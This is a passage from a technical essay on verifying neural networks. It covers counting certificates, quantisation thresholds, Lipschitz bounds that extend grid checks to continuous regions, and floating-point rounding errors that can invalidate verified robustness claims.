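Four extra bits make each rounding step 16 times finer, and in the first three rows the thresholds fall by factors of roughly 12 to 16. In the last row, the quantised network clips large values because its ranges are too small. More bits don't repair clipping, so the threshold hardly falls between 12 and 16 bits. Across all twelve networks and settings in the paper's table, the average shares are 54.6%, 95.4% and 99.2%. (The paper's text gives 90.4% for 12 bits, which doesn't match the table.)

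The 8-bit digit classifier agrees with the original on 98.7% of the test images, but the threshold guarantees agreement on only 14% of them. A single unusual input can set the threshold for a whole label, and test images are rarely that unusual. A counting certificate with this margin would mark most ordinary digits as possible violations. At 16 bits, the same approach would lose very little.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the thresholds while the network is running. If the 8-bit network's confidence is too low, their system tries more bits and, if necessary, the original network. It therefore always returns the original network's label, and the computation needed for multiplications falls by a factor of 3.8 on average. They also simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters, each lasting 300 seconds, with small ACAS Xu networks that made one decision per second. Their system followed the original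 flight paths exactly. Quantised networks alone deviated from those paths by an average of 4,669 feet at 16 bits and 72,104 feet at 8 bits, so rare disagreements can add up when each decision affects the next.

Neither tool produces a proof that a distrustful verifier could check, and both rely on a commercial solver, Gurobi. If a certificate took its margin from the solver, the verifier would have to trust Gurobi too. QEBVerif's layer-by-layer calculation suits a certificate better because the verifier can repeat it. The thresholds are also hard to compute for large networks. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested only small networks, and the solver still often reached its time limit of an hour and a half.

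### Does rounding make verification harder?

Deciding whether a violation exists can be harder for a rounded network than for a real-valued one. The problem is NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks and properties made of linear constraints. Henzinger and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks when the properties can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP and probably much more.

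The proof translates logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks. One neuron holds the truth table of a variable, with one bit for each combination of values of $k$ other variables, so its value is $2^k$ bits wide. The network's description stays short because it gives this width as a number, and no value that long is written out. For $k = 40$, the width takes 41 binary digits to write, but a single value of that width would fill 128 gibibytes.

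No real network uses such numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate this case from the ordinary one, in which the network's weights are already written in the format that the network uses:

| Number format | Linear properties | Properties of individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
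| Fixed-point, width given only as a number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point with a constant exponent width, precision given only as a number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating-point, widths given only as numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is a still larger class that allows solutions of exponential length. Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to the quantised network, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer language for properties. According to the table, the extra difficulty requires both a bit-level property and a width that the description states only as a number. In the first row, a violating input is still a short proof of the violation, because writing it down requires numbers no wider than the weights.

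A counting certificate for 8-, 16- or 32-bit numbers belongs in the first row, so the number of violations is still a #P count. Properties of individual bits add no difficulty, since the violation indicator already operates on bits. Using these number formats doesn't make counting easier either, because a network with one-bit inputs can evaluate any logical formula without rounding error.

Some tools handle rounding much better than others, even on problems in the same complexity class. Henzinger and colleagues sped up exact verification of quantised networks by up to three orders of magnitude and tested their method on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. It settled all 99 cases in which each pixel could change by up to 1 unit. When each pixel could change by up to 4 units, it settled 54 of 97 cases, while the best earlier method settled 1.

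A solver that works with linear constraints may have to treat each step of the rounding function as a separate case. In a field encoding, rounding adds about $s$ remainder bits per neuron to the trace, which creates far more work for the prover than for the verifier, and the certificate describes the fixed-point network exactly. Only the comparison with the real-valued network needs an error bound, which the encoder can reduce by choosing a larger $s$.

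## From grid points to a continuous input region

Even a very simple real-valued network can be safe at every grid input and unsafe on much of the region in between.

Take the 16 grid points $k/16$ in the interval from 0 up to but not including 1. After each one, the network has a tent made of three ReLUs. With $u = x - k/16$, the tent is

$$t(u) = 64\max\left(0, u - \tfrac{1}{64}\right) - 128\max\left(0, u - \tfrac{2}{64}\right) + 64\max\left(0, u - \tfrac{3}{64}\right).$$

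Each tent rises with slope 64 from 0 at $u = 1/64$ to 1 at $u = 2/64$, then falls back to 0 at $u = 3/64$ and stays there. The network's output is the sum of its 16 tents, and outputs above 1/2 are unsafe. The output is 0 at every grid point, so the count is 0. But in each gap the output exceeds 1/2 while $u$ is between 1.5/64 and 2.5/64. That range is 1/64 wide and the gap is 4/64 wide, so a quarter of the interval violates the property.

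Deep networks can do the same with fewer ReLUs. The function $T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 1/2)$ is a single tent over the whole interval. A network that applies $T$ 17 times in a row produces 65,536 tents with only 34 ReLUs. Its output is 0 at every point of a 16-bit grid and above 1/2 on half the interval. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses the same ability to fit fine detail into one input to prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one real input and one output. The proof packs all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ bits into an interval.

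### A threshold that covers the gaps

Counting grid points that come close to violating the property, as well as those that violate it, extends the certificate to the continuous region. Let $g(x)$ be the margin at $x$, so that the network is safe wherever $g(x) > 0$. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning $|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$, and every point of the region lies within $r$ of a grid point. The violation indicator now marks every grid point whose margin is at most $Lr$.

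If the count is zero, the whole region is safe. To prove this, take any $x$ in the region and a grid point $z$ within $r$ of it. The indicator did not mark $z$, so $g(z) > Lr$, and therefore

$$g(x) \ge g(z) - L\,\|x - z\| \ge g(z) - Lr > 0.$$

If the fixed-point margin can also be wrong by up to $E$, the threshold becomes $E + Lr$.

The tent network fails this test, as it should. Its margin is 1/2 minus the output, with $L = 64$. Inputs just below 1 are almost 1/16 away from the last grid point, 15/16, so $r = 1/16$ and the threshold is $Lr = 4$. The margin is 1/2 at all 16 grid points, which is below the threshold, so the count is 16 instead of 0.

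A safe network can fail the test. If the rule allowed outputs up to 2, the tent network would be safe everywhere, but its margins of 2 at the 16 grid points would still be below the threshold of 4. With 128 grid points, the threshold falls to 1/2. The smallest margin is 1, at the tips of the tents, so the count is zero and the certificate covers the interval.

Verification researchers have used this argument in several forms. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each class to decide how fine a grid must be for its points to represent the inputs around them. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from a single point $x_0$ with $g(x_0) > 0$. Continuity guarantees that some neighbourhood of $x_0$ is safe but doesn't give its size, while a Lipschitz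 constant gives a radius of $g(x_0)/L$. Unlike a uniform grid, a method that chooses its own points can therefore space them more widely where the margin is large.

The argument can also extend an existing proof to a slightly larger region. In an example from *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), a network's outputs are between 1 and 8 for all inputs in the square $[1,2] \times [1,2]$, and the rule allows outputs from −10 to 10. The square then grows by 0.01 on each side. The new points are at most 0.0141 from the old square, a distance the paper rounds up to 0.02. With $L = 100$, the outputs can change by at most 2, so they are between −1 and 10 and the rule still holds.

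### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

An overestimate of $L$ only makes the grid finer than necessary, but an underestimate can lead to certifying an unsafe network. Estimating $L$ from sample slopes is therefore risky. For example, the tent network outputs zero at all 16 grid points, so comparing those outputs would give an estimate of $L = 0$.

The weights give a safe upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) shows that networks made of the common layer types have a Lipschitz constant, and cites a bound based on the operator norms of the weight matrices. The operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a change in its input. ReLUs never stretch a change, so $L$ is at most the product of the layers' operator norms.

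If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the operator norm is the largest absolute row sum, which the verifier already needs for the rounding error. Three layers with row sums of 4 give a bound of 64 for each output and 128 for the difference between two outputs. Ten such layers give about 2.1 million for the difference.

This bound can be far too large, because it is calculated as if all the weights acted in the same direction at once. In the tent network, the absolute output weights add up to $16 \times 256 = 4096$, although the true constant is 64. To certify the version that allows outputs up to 2, the encoder would then need 8,192 grid points instead of 128, which takes six more bits.

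*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that finding the smallest valid $L$ is NP-hard and that a smaller constant can make verification much faster. The paper proposes trying to refute a claimed constant by searching for two inputs whose outputs differ by more than it allows, though failing to find such a pair doesn't confirm the constant. A solver can often prove a smaller constant than the product of the norms, particularly over a small region where many ReLUs are always on or always off. The verifier would then also need a proof of that constant, whereas it can recompute row sums itself.

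### How the number of bits grows

Suppose the network has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1 and the grid uses $b$ bits for each, so that $m = db$. If distance again means the largest change in any coordinate, $r = 2^{-b}$. A network whose smallest margin on the region is $\mu$ passes the test if

$$2^b > L/\mu.$$

Doubling $L$ or halving the margin therefore requires one more bit per input. The table uses the bounds for layers with row sums of 4.

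| Layers | Bound on $L$ | Smallest margin | Bits per input | $m$ for 5 inputs | $m$ for 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 1 | 8 | 40 | 6,272 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.01 | 14 | 70 | 10,976 |
| 10 | 2,097,152 | 1 | 22 | 110 | 17,248 |
| 10 | 2,097,152 | 0.01 | 28 | 140 | 21,952 |

Using Euclidean distance doesn't lower the best possible threshold $Lr$. The farthest corner of a 784-dimensional grid cell is $\sqrt{784} = 28$ spacings away, and the Lipschitz constant for this distance can be smaller by at most a factor of 28.

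With five inputs, the sum-check verifier can easily handle any of these grids, but a prover that has to go through every point can't.

A property that lets only a few inputs change at a time needs far fewer grid points. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) study how many pixels of an image must change before the network changes its answer. They search a grid of values for the changed pixels only, and use Lipschitz continuity to show that a fine enough grid search approaches the true minimum. For 20 images of handwritten digits and one changed pixel, this takes $28 \times 28 \times 20 = 15{,}680$ one-dimensional searches. With two changed pixels and 256 values for each, there are about 20 billion combinations per image, still far fewer than the $2^{6272}$ possible images.

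### When the share of grid points matches the share of volume

The natural continuous counterpart of a nonzero count is a volume. If 3% of the grid points violate the property, we would like to conclude that about 3% of the region does too.

Each grid point represents the small cube that begins there. A cube that is entirely safe or entirely unsafe contributes equally to both shares. Only a cube that contains both safe and unsafe inputs can make the shares differ, so they differ by at most the proportion of mixed cubes. In two dimensions with 100 × 100 squares, a straight boundary between safe and unsafe inputs crosses at most 199 of the 10,000 squares, which limits the error to about 2%. In the tent network every cube is mixed, so the bound is 100%, which doesn't limit the error at all.

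In the worst case, the share of grid points that violate a rule differs from the share of the interval that does by almost 100 percentage points. If the rule for the 34-ReLU network forbids outputs above 0.01, 99% of the interval violates it, but none of the 65,536 grid points do. If the rule instead requires outputs above 0.01, every grid point violates it, but only 1% of the interval does.

Two counts with the Lipschitz threshold give a guaranteed range. If $g(z) \le -Lr$, the whole cube around $z$ is unsafe or exactly on the boundary, and if $g(z) > Lr$, the whole cube is safe. Counting the boundary as unsafe, the violating share $V$ of the volume therefore satisfies

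$$\frac{\#\{z : g(z) \le -Lr\}}{2^m} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \frac{\#\{z : g(z) \le Lr\}}{2^m}.$$

For the original tent network, where $V$ is 25%, the 16-point grid gives a useless range of 0 to 100%. With 256 points the range is 18.8% to 43.8%, and with 1,024 points it is 23.4% to 29.7%.

### Is a discrete input space "without loss of generality"?

Marzari and colleagues' #DNN-Verification problem is to count a network's violating inputs. They assume a discrete input space "without loss of generality", since the grid can be as fine as the machine allows. They say their algorithms don't need a discrete space if the underlying verifier can handle continuous values.

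The assumption causes little error in the two-input example, where 87.7% of the 10,201 grid points are violations. The other 1,250 points would exactly fill a 25-by-50 block. If they do form that block, its area is between 0.24 × 0.49 and 0.25 × 0.5, depending on where it ends between the grid lines, so violations cover between 87.5% and 88.2% of the input region.

Their exact algorithm is also safer than their definition. It uses a verifier to check whether a box contains any violation, then whether it contains any safe input. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats. A verifier that works with real numbers checks every input in the box, including those between grid points. For the tent network, it would find a violation on the first call, although the discrete definition gives a count of 0. The boxes must also touch, since splitting the interval into 0–0.49 and 0.5–1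 leaves the inputs between 0.49 and 0.5 unchecked. Sum-check adds up values at the grid points only, so a counting certificate doesn't cover the inputs between them.

Their experiments depend on the chosen resolution, too. Marzari and colleagues also built CountingProVe, a faster method that estimates the violation rate by repeatedly splitting the region, following one half at random and scaling up an exact count from what remains. For one property of the ACAS Xu aircraft system, they tried three resolutions:

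| Decimal digits | Average width of the interval for the violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 percentage points | 213 minutes |
| 3 | 2.83 percentage points | 242 minutes |
| 5 | 2.2 percentage points | 315 minutes |

The paper's main experiments use three digits, far below the machine's limit. For one ACAS Xu network, the paper converts a violation rate of at least 2.35% into "at least" 23,547 violations. This number matches a grid of 1,001 × 1,001 points, but the network has five inputs. With 1,001 values for each input, the same rate would mean more than 20 trillion violations, so a count is hard to interpret unless its grid is stated.

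Counting every number the machine can represent wouldn't measure volume well either, if the machine uses floating-point numbers. The common 32-bit format has 1,065,353,216 values from 0 up to but not including 1, and just over half of them are below $10^{-19}$. A network that fails on every input below $10^{-19}$ and nowhere else would fail on more than half of these values but on almost none of the interval.

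The proof that counting is #P-complete assumes inputs of 0 and 1. It turns a logical formula into a network that computes the OR of three inputs as $1 - \max(0, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. With inputs of 0 and 1, this correctly gives 1 for seven of the eight combinations. Marzari and colleagues suggest that a finer grid would also work, and state that only inputs of 0 and 1 can satisfy the whole formula. But the inputs 1/2, 1/2 and 0 also give 1. If each input can be 0, 1/2 or 1, the result is 1 for 23 of the 27 combinations, and on the continuous cube it is 1 for 5/6 of the volume. None of these extra solutions corresponds to a solution of the formula.

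The hardness result also holds for finer grids and for exact volumes, so it doesn't depend on the inputs being discrete. On a finer grid, the property can also require $\min(x, 1-x) = 0$ for every input $x$, which leaves only 0 and 1. For volumes, the network can first send each input through a very steep ramp at 1/2, which turns almost every value into 0 or 1. Each solution of the formula then occupies nearly $2^{-n}$ of the volume, where $n$ is the number of variables. If the ramp is steep enough, anyone who could compute the volume exactly could multiply it by $2^n$ and round to get the number of solutions.

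Later writers have mostly treated the problem as one of volume. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes the exact violation rate as the unsafe regions' share of the total input volume. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe #DNN-Verification as computing the volume of violating inputs.

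### Regions that are almost entirely safe

The same research group has since developed methods that return whole regions with a statistical guarantee. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe. The paper uses the number of points as a proxy for volume, because any continuous region has infinitely many points. The tool draws $n$ random inputs from a box and returns the box as safe if all of them are safe, or as unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and continues, down to a minimum size.

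The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If the unsafe share of a box is larger than $1 - R$, then $n$ random inputs are all safe with probability less than $R^n$. With 3,500 inputs per box and $R = 99.5\%$, the guarantee holds for up to 10,000 boxes at once with 99.9% confidence. For a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find that 78.5% of the region was safe. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%.

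Random sampling would almost certainly expose the tent network, because its violations fill a quarter of the interval and the chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss them is about $10^{-437}$. But up to 0.5% of each box that ε-ProVe returns as safe may be unsafe. If violations make up a millionth of a box, 3,500 random inputs miss all of them 99.7% of the time. A count of zero with the Lipschitz threshold rules out those violations too.

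A newer tool, RF-ProVe, aims to describe a region with fewer boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, train many shallow decision trees on sample inputs to propose boxes in which the network gives a certain output. They then test the boxes with further random inputs. For $R = 99.5\%$ and 99.9% confidence in a single box, this takes 1,379 inputs. They compared it with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, a tool whose boxes contain no errors, on an aircraft-control task:

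| Tool | Boxes | Share of the target region covered | Wrong share of the returned volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

Without the additional tests, the share that was wrong on this task rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. The RF-ProVe paper states its guarantees in terms of volume but says that one can assume inputs are discretised to machine precision.

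Exact methods remain slow. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), an exact method takes 6,352 seconds on average to map the target region of small collision-avoidance networks, while PREMAP covers 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds without errors. The statistical tools are probably the better choice for an auditor who wants to know roughly how often a network fails, but they are less suitable for showing that it never fails. Marzari and Marchesini note that the number of samples needed to measure a violation rate to within $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and that direct enumeration may be more appropriate when violations are extremely rare.

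### Devices that can deliver only grid points

The strongest argument for a discrete input space is that many networks receive only discrete inputs. A camera with 8 bits per pixel records each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses this fact to justify a finite, exhaustive search for misclassified images.

If the tent network reads a 4-bit sensor that delivers only multiples of 1/16, its output is always 0 and it is safe. It can't be proved safe on the continuous interval, but only because it fails on inputs between those multiples, which the sensor never delivers. For such a device, the certificate needs no Lipschitz constant and no argument about the gaps between grid points. The count is the number of possible sensor readings on which the network fails.

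Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, shows that the distinction between grid points and continuous inputs matters in practice. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats pixels as real numbers and rounds them to whole numbers at the end. Rounding rarely affects cruder attacks that change pixels by 10%, but this attack makes much smaller changes, which rounding can undo. The paper therefore counts only attacks that still work as valid images, and where necessary searches nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel at a time. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examines 35 attack methods and finds that almost all of them produce real-valued examples, which may no longer fool the network once converted back into images.

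This defence works only if the grid contains every value that enters the network. Preprocessing often creates values outside the grid. If software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, the network receives multiples of 1/4, such as 100.25, most of which are not on an 8-bit grid. Rotating an image or correcting its brightness can have the same effect. In ACAS Xu, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds that other software calculates from sensor data, so the sensors' resolution doesn't directly give a grid for the network.

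The encoder can solve this by including the preprocessing in the certificate and counting over the raw readings. For a 784-pixel network that averages blocks of four, the raw image has 3,136 pixels, so $m$ rises from 6,272 to 25,088 bits. Alternatively, the grid can contain every possible average. There are 1,021 possible averages, so ten bits per pixel are enough and $m$ is 7,840. This grid includes every image the preprocessing can produce, so a count of zero still applies to the device.

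A certificate for one device may not cover its replacement. A 12-bit camera has 16 times as many brightness levels as an 8-bit one, so a count over the old levels leaves out most of the new ones. The owner then needs a new certificate or a Lipschitz threshold that covers the gaps between the old levels.

A designer can also make the grid match the inputs by rounding every input to the nearest grid point just before it enters the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs. But the property may still be about the true situation, not the rounded input. If a rule applies when another aircraft is less than 500 feet away, a true distance of 499.9 feet might round to 500. The certificate must therefore apply the rule to every grid point within one rounding error of the 500-foot limit.

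In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) approximate the ACAS Xu system, including how the aircraft move after each decision, by rounding its states. When they couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they refined the rounding until they found collisions that also occur in the original system. Running the original system is enough to confirm such a collision. A proof that the rounded system is safe would not transfer to the original as easily, unless the deployed system rounds its inputs in the same way.

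## From the real-valued network to the program that runs

If the threshold covers the gaps between grid points, a count of zero shows that the real-valued network is safe on a continuous region. The deployed program only approximates that network. It usually uses floating-point arithmetic, which can round after every addition and multiplication, and its output for one image can depend on how many other images it processes at the same time.

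### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number is a whole number, called the significand, multiplied by a power of two. In the common 32-bit format the significand has at most 24 bits, so the format contains every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, but only the even ones from there to $2^{25}$. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one with the even significand. Unless the result is too large for the format or extremely close to zero, rounding changes it by at most a fraction $u = 2^{-24}$ of its value.

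In this format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right is 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ is halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to $2^{24}$. Reordered as $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$, the sum is 1. The 64-bit format has a 53-bit significand and gives 1 in both orders, so the result depends on the precision as well as the order.

Integer addition is exact unless a value overflows, so the order of addition doesn't affect the fixed-point network's result. A floating-point dot product with a thousand terms can be summed in very many orders, and the network's designer rarely chooses one. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO* that chip makers' libraries reorder sums and merge operations for speed. The scheduling of parallel threads can also change the result between two runs on the same graphics processor.

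### Verified networks that fail when they run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning it is supposed to either prove a property or find a violation. They took images that MIPVerify had certified as robust and dimmed each one until the certificate barely held. Then they searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image that a real implementation labels differently.

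They did this for 32 handwritten digits and 32 photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolution layers on ordinary and graphics processors. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases: 32 of the 64 that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and 50 of the 256 that used the other four methods.

Looser verifiers have some protection against such errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that sometimes gives no answer, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. But Jia and Rinard constructed another network on which CROWN did fail. They also warn against informal safety margins, such as verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error is that small.

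Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the real-valued network's output. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce, given its hardware, number format, libraries and order of operations. More careful arithmetic in the verifier therefore isn't enough for practical soundness.

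Suppose a verifier computes an interval for the three-term sum $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$, rounding outward whenever it has to. Working from left to right, it rounds nothing and gets exactly 1. This is correct for the real-valued sum, but a program that adds 1 to $2^{24}$ before subtracting outputs 0. If the verifier uses the program's order, it gets an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

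Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran them on versions of a digit classifier modified to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of additions. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. With one version, processing ten images at a time on a graphics processor instead of one was enough to switch between the two.

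A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the 100 test images. All eight verifiers passed this test on the version whose order dependence was easiest to detect, but they all failed on the version that depended on precision and on one that misbehaved only for very rare orders. On a version of intermediate difficulty, only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. None of their eight test environments triggered the rare orders, but they argue that a verifier should cover those orders anyway, since listing the orders that a complex system might use is very hard.

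Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the program is deterministic and the verifier copies its order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown, neither adding the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute value always gives the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard.

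A counting certificate can avoid that search by using a bound that holds for every order at once. When a program adds $n$ numbers $x_i$ in any order without overflow, its error is at most

$$\gamma_{n-1} \sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \text{where } \gamma_k = (1+u)^k - 1 \approx ku.$$

For the three-term sum, the bound is about $2 \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot 2^{25} = 4$. The actual error is at most 1, so the bound is loose, but it covers both orders. It still depends on the precision, because $u$ does.

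### Robustness certificates for floating-point programs

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to certify whole networks. It starts from the usual Lipschitz certificate, which certifies an input as robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ if its margin exceeds $L\varepsilon$. Since $L$ is normally an overestimate, the slack might also absorb the program's rounding errors.

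Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image classifiers tested, but only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search then found counterexamples to 24, 204 and 370 certificates for the three networks, or between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued.

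The alteration didn't change the Lipschitz constants, so a certifier that analyzes only the real-valued network couldn't have detected it. Both images in each refuting pair had ordinary 8-bit pixels, so even a device that delivers only grid inputs needs a floating-point term, although it doesn't need a Lipschitz term.

The floating-point program has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-valued network and bounds the rounding error separately, under these assumptions:

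- The network consists of fully connected layers, with no activation function on the output.
- Each activation function acts on one value at a time, maps 0 to 0, has a Lipschitz constant and causes no rounding. ReLU and absolute value qualify, but sigmoid and tanh don't.
- Every operation rounds to the nearest number, and the program keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. (An extension covers programs that do replace them, but Murray hasn't machine-checked it.)
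- The weights, biases and inputs are finite numbers in the program's own format.

This list omits the order of additions because the bound holds for any order. However, the machine-checked version of the proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq, fixes a particular order.

Let $r_\ell$ be a bound on the size of the real-valued network's values after layer $\ell$, and $D_\ell$ a bound on how far the program's values are from them, both in Euclidean distance. For a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs per neuron, weights $W$ and biases $b$, the recurrence is

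$$D_\ell = \bigl(\|W\| + \kappa\,\||W|\|\bigr)\, D_{\ell-1} + \kappa\,\||W|\|\; r_{\ell-1} + u\|b\| + \text{a tiny term}.$$

Here $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights, the outer bars denote the operator norm, and $\kappa = \gamma_n + u(1+\gamma_n)$, which is about $(n+1)u$. The tiny term covers results very close to zero. As in the fixed-point recurrence, each layer multiplies the old error and adds a new one. In fixed point the new error is at most half a unit whatever the values are, but in floating point it is proportional to their size. A network whose large intermediate values later cancel can therefore have small outputs and large errors.

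All of this presupposes that nothing overflows. Let $F_{\max}$ be the largest finite number in the format, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for 32 bits. Murray's condition for each layer is

$$S\,(1+\gamma_n) + \|b\|_\infty + \text{a tiny term} < F_{\max},$$

where $S$ is the largest Euclidean norm of any neuron's weights, multiplied by $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$, and $\|b\|_\infty$ is the largest bias in absolute value. The largest single weight times $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$ must also be below $F_{\max}$. The calculation alternates between the two bounds: the overflow check for a layer uses the error bound from the layer before, and the layer's own error bound then relies on that check.

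An input is certified only if the program's margin there exceeds $L\varepsilon + E_1 + E_2$. The term $E_1$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at that input, and $E_2$ bounds it at every other input within $\varepsilon$. Murray needs both terms because the proof uses the program's margin at the first input to bound the real-valued network's margin there, applies the Lipschitz constant to bound the network's margin at a second input, and then uses that to bound the program's margin at the second input.

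The certified radius shrinks by about $(E_1 + E_2)/L$. For one network that recognises 62 kinds of handwritten characters, the average rounding allowance is 8% of the average $L\varepsilon$, so certifying a distance of 0.3 is roughly as hard as certifying 0.324 without rounding. For a photo classifier with the same hidden layers, the allowance is 109% of $L\varepsilon$, so certifying a distance of 0.141 is about as hard as certifying 0.295 without rounding. The percentage is higher for the photo classifier because photographs have more pixels and larger norms, which increase the rounding errors, and because the distance being certified is smaller.

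Murray reports the loss as the share of test inputs that the method can certify:

| Network | Distance | Real arithmetic | 32-bit program | 32-bit program, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
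| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses the actual rounding error on each test input, measured with a 64-bit run of the network. A counting certificate can't do this for $2^m$ grid inputs, so it has to use worst-case bounds. With these bounds, the method certified no inputs in the 16-bit format.

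The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no machine-checked proof, but it uses exact fractions for everything except the operator norms. Computing those exactly took tens of hours for the photo classifier's first layer, so Murray computes them in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the resulting error. A counting certificate that uses row sums can avoid this problem because absolute weights are easy to add exactly.

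### The whole guarantee

These bounds make it possible to connect a count of zero to the deployed program. For an input $x$, let $g(x)$ be the real-valued network's margin and $h(x)$ the program's margin. For a grid input $z$, let $\tilde g(z)$ be the fixed-point network's margin. Four conditions have to hold:

1. At every grid input $z$ with a valid trace, $\tilde g(z)$ and $g(z)$ differ by at most $E$, the fixed-point rounding term.
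2. Every point of the region lies within $r$ of a grid input, and $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on the region.
3. At every representable input $x$ in the region, the program doesn't overflow, and $h(x)$ and $g(x)$ differ by at most $F$, whatever the order of operations.
4. The threshold $t$ is at least $E + Lr + F$.

The violation indicator marks a grid input as bad if its trace is invalid or if $\tilde g(z) \le t$. The encoding turns failed range checks into flags so that inputs with invalid traces stay in the sum. With several competing labels, the indicator marks an input as bad if the margin over any of them is at most $t$.

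Now suppose that the true count is zero, and not merely a multiple of the prime. Take any representable input $x$ in the region, and a grid input $z$ within $r$ of it. The indicator did not mark $z$, so its trace is valid and $\tilde g(z) > t$. Therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
h(x) &\ge g(x) - F \\
&\ge g(z) - Lr - F \\
&\ge \tilde g(z) - E - Lr - F \\
&> t - E - Lr - F \;\ge\; 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The program's margin is positive, so the program satisfies the property at $x$. The program can receive only inputs that its format can represent, so this argument covers every input it can receive from the region.

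Murray's certificate uses the program's observed margin at the centre of a region and includes two floating-point terms. The count uses the fixed-point margin at $z$, so this argument has only one floating-point term, and $E$ replaces the other.

### The three-layer example

The earlier example had three layers with row sums of 4, eight fractional bits, and weights and inputs that this format represents exactly. The rounding error in the difference between two outputs was at most 0.082, and the Lipschitz constant of this difference was at most 128.

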